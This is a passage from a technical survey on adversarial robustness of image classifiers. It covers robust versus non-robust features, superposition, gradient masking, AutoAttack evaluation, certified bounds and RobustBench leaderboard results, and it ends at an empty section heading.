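The adversarially trained models have gradients about 50 to 100 times smaller. However, these are gradients of the loss, and the condition above uses the gradient of the margin. With two labels, the size of the loss gradient equals the size of the margin gradient times the probability of the wrong label, so it also shrinks when the network is very confident. On the standard ResNet-50, ten steps of PGD failed on 0.25% of the pictures. The average gradient norm on these was only 0.03, yet AutoAttack left no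 picture correctly classified. The loss was probably too flat there for PGD to find a direction, which is a case of gradient masking. Confidence probably doesn't explain the whole table, because the standard models are more accurate and probably more confident, which would make their loss gradients smaller.

Small gradients seem to cause much of the robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B network only on unperturbed pictures and added a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. The network reached 51.6% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training with three PGD steps, and training needed five passes through the network per batch instead of eight. At 1/255 the gap was 0.4 points. The smaller gap makes sense, since the gradient at the original picture describes the loss best close to that picture.

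The penalty worked only in networks with smooth activations. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 6.8% robust accuracy with ReLUs and 30.0% with GELUs, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave about 32% with either activation. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also fell to 16.9%, so the penalty seems to have disrupted training as a whole. The researchers attribute this to the kinks in ReLU networks, which make a penalty on the gradient hard to minimise.

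*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) compares the loss surface before and after adversarial training and finds that training also sharply reduces its curvature. Simple attacks work almost as well as elaborate ones on an adversarially trained network, because on a surface with little curvature the first gradient already points roughly the right way. In Mądry and colleagues' tests of wide CIFAR-10 networks, replacing FGSM with twenty steps of PGD lowered the standard network's accuracy by nearly three times as many percentage points as it lowered the adversarially trained network's.

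How straight the loss surface becomes depends on the attack used in training. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* plots the loss around a CIFAR-10 test image. The surface is strongly bent after training with one PGD step and much smoother after training with eight. Under a strong attack at 8/255, networks trained with one or two steps had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Training with four steps raised this to 45.9%, and sixteen steps raised it only to 46.1%, so most of the benefit comes once the attack has enough steps to expose the bends. However, Teymourian and colleagues made a smaller network robust with two-step training.

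Attacks at several perturbation limits give a rough measure of the distance to the decision boundary. For the standard Swin-B network, AutoAttack found an adversarial example within 1/255 of every picture it had classified correctly. The adversarially trained version classified 77.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, and under attack it classified 72.5% correctly at 1/255, 67.4% at 2/255 and 56.1% at 4/255. AutoAttack therefore found no adversarial example within 4/255 for nearly three quarters of the pictures that this version classified correctly when unaltered. The true distances may be shorter, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

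### Robust and non-robust features

The geometry describes a robust model but doesn't explain why ordinary training produces such large gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, traces these gradients to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that tiny changes to the input can reverse.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every input. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on unaltered inputs, but the attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation. The second input in the earlier example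 of one training step was a feature of this kind.

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer one type of feature to the other. Ilyas and colleagues show this mathematically for two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions centred on μ and −μ. As an illustration, take two independent inputs:

- The first averages 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
- The second averages 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1.

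Both are equally informative, because each average lies one standard deviation from zero, but an attacker can cancel the first with a shift of only 0.1. The best ordinary classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 10 and 1. Adversarial training with a small ℓ2 limit learns the same means but inflates the variances. A variance of v becomes

v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4),

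where c grows with the perturbation limit. If c is 0.1, the variances rise from 0.01 to 0.137 and from 1 to 1.19, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.84. The fragile input loses most of its influence. At the centre of class +1, the score falls from 2 to 0.91, but the length of the gradient falls from 10.05 to 1.11, so the distance to the boundary grows from 0.20 to 0.82. The margin is smaller and the model more robust, as in the earlier pair, though its clean accuracy falls from about 92% to 86%.

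Nobody can list the features in real pictures, so the researchers built altered datasets to test what networks learned from them. They started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each training picture x, they picked another training picture at random and changed it step by step until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last layer before the output. They gave the changed picture the label of x. The new dataset should therefore contain mainly the features that the robust network used. They then trained a new network on this dataset in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure starting with a standard network. The accuracies below are on CIFAR-10's original test pictures, under PGD with two ℓ2 limits.

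| Training | Clean | ℓ2 limit 0.25 | ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, data from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, data from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the first altered dataset made a network somewhat robust without any adversarial examples. At the larger perturbation limit, its accuracy was less than a third of the original robust network's, so filtering the data provides only part of the robustness that adversarial training does.

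The other experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For each picture, the researchers chose a wrong label, perturbed the picture within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 until a standard network predicted that label, and stored the perturbed picture with it. To a person, the dataset looks mislabelled. When they chose the wrong labels at random, a new network trained on this data still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

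They also built a version in which each picture had the label of the next class in the list, so dogs were labelled "frog" and frogs were labelled "horse". A network that learned shapes from this data would call a real frog a horse. Only the small perturbations linked the label "frog" to anything found in real frogs. A network trained on this data still labelled 43.7% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 64.4%.

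### Objections to the feature account

In the version with random labels, the classifier can also learn from robust features. Visible features such as shape initially have no connection with a randomly chosen label, but a perturbation towards "frog" can create one by adding a faint trace of a robust frog feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten features from a robust linear model. A classifier using only these features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-label data. When trained on the shifted-label data, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, so he found no leakage of robust features there. The 43.7% result with shifted labels is therefore the stronger evidence, although its accuracy is lower.

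A network can also learn from wrong labels on unperturbed pictures. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network for two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong and labeled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these pictures reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, in an indirect form of distillation (training one model to imitate another). In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply with their own hypothesis, that the second network learns the first network's features. For example, if the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the second network can learn the association from that mistake.

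Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) gives stronger evidence against the broad reading of the earlier paper's title. He trained ten extra networks and searched for perturbations that made one network predict a chosen wrong label while the ten others kept predicting the right one. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, this worked on the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the perturbations had the same effect on a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A new network trained on these examples classified 2.5% of the original test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD examples. These perturbations therefore fool a network without containing anything useful about the target class.

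Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contains no fragile pattern. Each picture is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so overfitting alone can create adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They add that the failed transfer supports their view that perturbations transfer between models that share features.

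In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning. They trained networks on the altered datasets with methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then fitted a linear classifier to the features the networks had learned. They compared each classifier's accuracy with the accuracy reached by the same training on natural pictures. In the worst case among four training methods on CIFAR-10, the data from a robust network retained 79% of that accuracy, while the data from a standard network retained only 31%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training.

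They also repeated the robust-dataset experiment with AutoAttack. A network trained on that dataset had a robust accuracy of 18.9% at the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, slightly less than the original 21.9%. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, one such network had a robust accuracy of 12.4%. A network trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture, had 0.2% at the same limit.

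The shifted-label experiment still gives good evidence that standard classifiers rely partly on small, fragile patterns that help them classify ordinary pictures. The claim that the data alone determines robustness has much weaker support, because the training method and the amount of overfitting also matter.

### Superposition

Superposition means that a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this overlap is a major cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. "Feature" here means a direction in the network's activations, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use it for any function of the input.

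Overlap normally does little harm because only a few features are active at once. If feature i has activation a and its direction has an inner product of 0.1 with that of feature j, then feature j appears to have an activation of 0.1a. The network can learn a threshold that suppresses these small false signals, but an attacker can exceed it by slightly activating many overlapping features. If 50 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target's apparent activation. Many tiny changes also add up in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but here they add up among the network's internal features. The false signals can then cause more interference in later layers.

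Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The networks store more features when each one is rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often the features appeared. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to a perturbation 10% as long as the input, although vulnerability dipped where the network stores pairs of features in opposite directions. Training the networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples reduced the number of features stored per dimension. Interference between features was on average twice as high in the ordinary network the researchers examined as in its robust counterpart.

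Nobody can yet count the features in a full-sized network, so the ResNet-18 experiments used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. More superposition should make this harder. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust ImageNet networks more accurately. PGD examples also activated more of the autoencoders' features than unaltered pictures did. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features was 126 for unaltered pictures, 128 for FGSM examples and 351 for PGD examples.

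In the small networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. However, these networks reconstruct artificial inputs, and the experiments measured reconstruction error, not wrong labels. In ResNet-18, the researchers could change only the robustness. A network that has dropped its non-robust features would also have fewer features to store, so the autoencoder results fit both accounts. To explain the shifted-label experiment, Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. They acknowledge that adversarial examples may have several causes and that they can't tell how much superposition contributes in real models.

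### Gradients that people can recognise

Displayed as a picture, the gradient of a standard classifier looks like noise, while that of an adversarially trained model resembles the input, with visible outlines of the object. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the strength of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges in the picture. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the average correlation (calculated on logarithms) was −0.45 for a standard Swin-B network and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. The standard network was most sensitive in flat areas of the picture, and the robust one around edges.

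The example with two inputs suggests why. A line from the centre of class −1 to the centre of class +1 runs mostly along the second input. The ordinary classifier's weights, which are also its gradient, are (10, 1) and form an angle of about 79° with this line. The adversarially trained weights are (0.73, 0.84) and form an angle of about 35°. Moving an input along the robust classifier's gradient therefore changes it in roughly the way the classes differ. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this, but only for their model with normal distributions, and they compare the worst possible angle for the two classifiers.

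Training a network to have such gradients also makes it more robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rewarded a Swin-B network for aligning its gradients with image edges, without using adversarial examples, and it reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.8% clean accuracy. They take this as evidence that a gradient's resemblance to the picture directly causes robustness. The reward depends only on the gradient's direction, but training may also have reduced its size, which could account for some of the robustness.

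### Comparison with human categories

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust models, which have recognisable gradients, also categorise images as people do. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the two confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They adjusted the input of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, instead of changing pixels directly, so most results contained object-like forms. This gave 1,008 images from eight classes. Each image went to ten of the 60 participants, who chose between the two classes.

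Each classifier was tested on images designed to make it disagree with another model, and it matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other nine people matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their choice only about 50% of the time.

The average for the four classifiers had to be about 50%, however, because the two models in a pair disagree about every image made for them, so only one can match a person's choice. The comparison between models is more informative, and no model did clearly better than its rivals. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's probabilities, that model scored at least 85.5%, well above what any of the models scored with real people.

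Testing models that had no part in making an image gives a fairer estimate of the gap. The researchers tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench on all the images. On average, these matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, which is clearly better than chance, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the search selected images for disagreement among robust classifiers but not among people.

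The study includes no standard models, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings a classifier closer to human categories. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model when it and a standard model disagreed. But the training objective constrains predictions only within the perturbation limit around natural pictures, and the generated images could fall outside that limit. Among the 17 additional classifiers, the researchers found no significant link between robust accuracy and agreement with people.

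## How far attack success falls, and how false robustness is found out

An attack can fail on a picture either because no adversarial example lies within the limit or because the attacker searched badly, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Researchers attacked published defences again with better methods and found that many owed their scores to bad searches.

### Gradient masking

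Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are no longer useful to an attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, PGD fails, but an attacker who finds the right direction by other means can still fool the model.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the original papers' perturbation limits.

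One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the colour usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The inventors combined this encoding with adversarial training, attacked the resulting model with their own method, and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031.

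Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally to get the network's output, but computed the gradient as if each jump from zero to one were a gradual slope. This technique, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), reduced robust accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained only against the inventors' weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

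Other defences add randomness. One resized each ImageNet picture by a random amount and put it at a random position inside a blank border. Under its inventors' strongest attack, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the pictures it had originally got right. They considered an attack covering many more of the random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

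Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs the picture through a very long computation. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move a picture closer to the training data before classifying it. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 46%, which BPDA reduced to 9%. Diffusion purification, a later defence, cleans pictures with an image generator. *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026), cites experiments from 2025 in which this defence's robustness also collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws.

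Both defences without masked gradients were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and could not refute the published claims about it. The other network reached only 15%, even at half the perturbation limit, but its authors had claimed little more.

Adversarial training can still mask gradients. This happens when one-step training collapses, and Talluri cites a 2025 finding that it also happens under some training settings with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training.

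A few comparisons help to expose masking:

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
- Random guessing within the limit should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit should raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit should fool any classifier on every picture.

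Thermometer encoding failed the black-box comparison in its inventors' tests. Perturbations computed on another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence also try an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence.

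### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and inventors have little incentive to break their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, intended as a minimum test that anyone could run without adjusting it. It runs four attacks on each picture and counts the model as fooled if any of them works.

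**APGD-CE** is PGD with an automatic step size and the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy). It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. This guards against a badly chosen step size, which can make a weak model look robust.

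**Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, because cross-entropy fails on extremely confident networks. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one scores 20 points higher. The wrong label then has a probability of about two in a billion, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every prediction the same but lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

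The "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) loss avoids this. For a correctly classified picture, it divides the gap between the two highest scores by the gap between the highest and the third highest, then negates the result. Scores of 10, 7 and 2 give −3/8, as do scores of 100, 70 and 20. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10.

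**FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of maximizing the loss within the limit. It uses gradients of the scores rather than the loss, and can work on some models with masked gradients.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients, so it is included to test models whose gradients are useless to an attacker. It makes random changes to the picture and keeps those that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries.

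Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack isn't enough. Every column except the last gives accuracies they measured themselves, at limits of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
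| Control of level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Modified softmax loss | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The three gradient attacks give very similar results on the adversarially trained network. On the second and third networks, APGD-CE finds almost no adversarial examples while APGD-DLR succeeds, as expected if the cross-entropy gradient had vanished. On k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, Square Attack succeeds more often than every gradient attack, which is a clear sign of masking.

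Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one of them, by more than ten points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For the one exception, it was 0.03 points higher, and the original test had used 180 restarts of PGD. They also tested nine randomised models, and all nine scored below their published figures.

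The new DLR loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness averaged 54.8% accuracy against the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy. Choosing the step size automatically reduced this to 54.0%, and switching to the DLR loss as well reduced it to 48.5%.

The most robust networks in the re-test all used variants of adversarial training. Their published figures were somewhat too high, often by two to five points, but the networks remained robust. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues still showed a mild version of one warning sign, because Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 88.6%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 90.6%.

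AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Its four attacks left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues reduced this to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack 30 times. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, which closely match the kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues described. These rules may exclude some good defences, but Croce and colleagues preferred that to overstating robustness.

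AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows why researchers keep using it. A CIFAR-10 network trained by standard adversarial training had 60.1% accuracy under FGSM, 51.6% under twenty steps of PGD, 49.8% under a hundred steps and 48.2% under AutoAttack. An add-on called FTA2C raised accuracy under the hundred-step attack by 1.2 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.1%, no better than without it.

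Some figures labelled "AutoAttack" come from only part of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and uses a quarter of the test images, and reports that this makes its figures about half a point higher than RobustBench's.

### Upper bounds and certificates

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed.

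A certified figure is a lower bound because it counts only the pictures for which a calculation proves that no permitted perturbation changes the label. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range each colour value can take and works out the lowest and highest possible value of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is still above the highest possible score of every other label, the prediction is certified.

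These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and one unit computes x while another computes −x. Their sum is always zero, but adding the two ranges gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors accumulate through the layers, so the method may fail to certify a picture that is safe.

When a network is trained to be certified, the two bounds can be very close. The small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a certified robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, which differ by 40 of the 10,000 test pictures. Among the MNIST networks Croce and Hein tested at ε = 0.3, the most robust had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack.

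On CIFAR-10, however, certified training at this limit has greatly reduced accuracy. The small network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) attributes the difference between adversarial and certified training to the bound each minimises on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound and usually produces networks that are hard to certify, while certified training minimises an upper bound and produces networks that are easier to certify but less accurate.

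Recent methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues train a network so that its probabilities for perturbed images match those an adversarially trained teacher gives for the original images. They also add a loss from interval bounds, and report better certified accuracy than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

A robustness theorem gives a certificate only if its conditions provably hold. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) combine a network that turns pictures into lists of features with a classifier that compares those features to stored examples. If the network stretches distances by at most a factor of L near a picture, and the classifier tolerates feature changes of size ε, the whole model tolerates changes of size ε/L to the picture. For example, if L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the model tolerates changes of size 0.05. But training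 enforces the limit on stretching only at randomly sampled points, so it may fail between them. Khan and colleagues therefore call the model's robustness empirical, not certified.

Certificates also depend on the software that computes them. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

### The current figures

For each network, RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy found by AutoAttack or by any better attack it has accepted. The table uses these figures from the April 2026 CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which limits perturbations to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

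| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct predictions lost per 10,000 pictures | Attack success on correctly classified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 9,478 | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 4,310 | 49.5% |
| Best entry from 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 3,016 | 33.6% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 2,523 | 27.7% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 2,220 | 23.8% |
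| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1,997 | 21.3% |

Adversarial training cut the attack success rate, the share of a network's correct predictions that an attacker can change, from 100% to about half. Later work, much of it with additional training data, cut it to about a fifth on the best network. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, used 300 million synthetic images. Progress has slowed, as the success rate fell by almost 22 points between the network of Mądry and colleagues and the best entry from 2020, but by only about 6 points in the next four years.

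The four published defences at the bottom of the leaderboard have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Each still classifies at least 89% of unaltered pictures correctly, so a user would notice nothing wrong until someone attacked the network.

Croce and colleagues found that the averages also hide large differences in robust accuracy between classes. Networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness did especially badly on deer. The differences were generally smaller, relative to average robust accuracy, in more robust networks.

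The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues still holds the CIFAR-10 record. The newest entries on the April 2026 leaderboard date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* also ranks the network first. On CIFAR-100, which has same-sized pictures in 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. That is an attack success rate of 43.3%, twice as high as on CIFAR-10 at the same limit.

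### How a record disappeared

MeanSparse held the CIFAR-10 robustness record when measured with AutoAttack, but a tailored attack removed its lead. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operator before every activation function in networks that had already been adversarially trained. For each channel, a set of related feature values, the operator replaces values within a set threshold of the channel's average with the average itself. If the average is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, then 0.45 and 0.58 both become 0.5, while 0.7 stays unchanged. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about the label but that attackers can exploit them.

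The gradient is zero inside that flat zone. Amini and colleagues knew this would block the training signal, so they added the operator only after training. The operator also blocks part of the signal an attacker needs. When testers used BPDA to get a usable gradient through the operator, the robust accuracy of the modified 2024 network fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without the operator.

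The same pattern occurs elsewhere on RobustBench. The neural ODE block in the table is an added layer that processes features by solving a differential equation. The attack on it used perturbations computed on the original network.

| Original network and add-on | Original network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues + MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
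| RaWideResNet-70-16 + MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 + MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 + neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the tailored attack more than cancelled the apparent gain, so the figures give no evidence that the add-ons help. They don't show that the add-ons do harm either, because not all of the originals have faced equally tailored attacks.

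This also affects the ImageNet record. Amini and colleagues claim 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255, measured with AutoAttack, compared with 59.56% for the best earlier network. Given what happened on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 59.56% is the safer figure for the state of the art. The adversarially trained Swin-L that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested has about the same robust accuracy. AutoAttack succeeded on about 24% of the images that the Swin-L had classified correctly, at half the limit used on CIFAR-10.

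### Larger perturbations and other norms

The training objective limits the loss only within the region that the attacker was allowed to search. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at four perturbation limits for PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Random guessing would score 10%. With free adversarial training, which needs less computation because it reuses each backward pass, robust accuracy was zero at 16/255. Some decline is unavoidable, because a large enough perturbation removes the object from the image.

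An attacker who changes the norm can leave the trained region without making the perturbation look large. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of 127 steps to a single value, far outside the ℓ∞ region of eight steps per value. Changing all 3,072 values by eight steps gives an ℓ2 length of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so neither region contains the other. Perfect robustness at the ℓ2 limit would guarantee resistance to ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.3 steps. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms.

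Patches and rotations are further outside the trained region. A sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels by any amount, and a small rotation moves every edge, so both can easily change individual colour values by more than eight steps. Croce and colleagues list patches, combinations of norms and perturbations unseen in training as possible additions to RobustBench.

Some protection does carry over to changes not chosen to fool the model. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with corruptions such as noise and blur, Croce and colleagues found that robust networks, particularly those trained with an ℓ2 limit, tended to do significantly better than standard ones. But this test averages over the corruptions, while an attacker can pick whichever change does the most damage.

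Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Against the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. Talluri's own tests on leading CIFAR-10 models found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness, but this is one researcher's result and needs independent confirmation.

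### Training for several perturbation types

The obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of perturbation. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks either on the most harmful perturbation type for each picture or on all types together. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no network trained against several attacks was as robust to each of them as a network trained against that attack alone. They also proved, for a simple statistical model of the data, that increasing robustness to one type must reduce robustness to another.

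A linear classifier with two inputs shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a point of class +1 lies at (1, 0.5) and the boundary passes through the origin. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both inputs by the full limit, while the sizes of an ℓ1 attacker's changes must add up to no more than the limit. The table gives the smallest limit at which each attacker reaches the boundary.

| Weights | Score | ℓ∞ attacker | ℓ1 attacker |
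|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The ℓ∞ attacker can change the second input without having to change the first any less, so it is better for the model to ignore the second input. The ℓ1 attacker has to divide a fixed total change between the inputs, so spreading the weight across them makes the attack harder. No choice of weights is best against both attackers.

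This kind of conflict prevents a model from being best at everything, but a compromise may still be useful. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* modifies PGD so that each step computes one move for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The network then trains on a single perturbation that can combine several types.

Talluri describes a 2025 method that continues training a robust network as new attack types appear. It adds a penalty on the network's output scores to preserve robustness to earlier attacks. Its developers tested more than 100 combinations of attacks, but all came from a list fixed in advance. The method doesn't guarantee robustness to attack types not included in training.

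## What data, model size and computing power add

An adversarially trained network is usually much more robust on the pictures it trained on than on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network against PGD on CIFAR-10. The network correctly classified almost all the perturbed training pictures, but only 47% of the perturbed test pictures. Its accuracy on unaltered test pictures was about 87%, so the failure was mainly in robustness. On MNIST, the gap between training and test robustness was small.

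### Why robustness can need more examples

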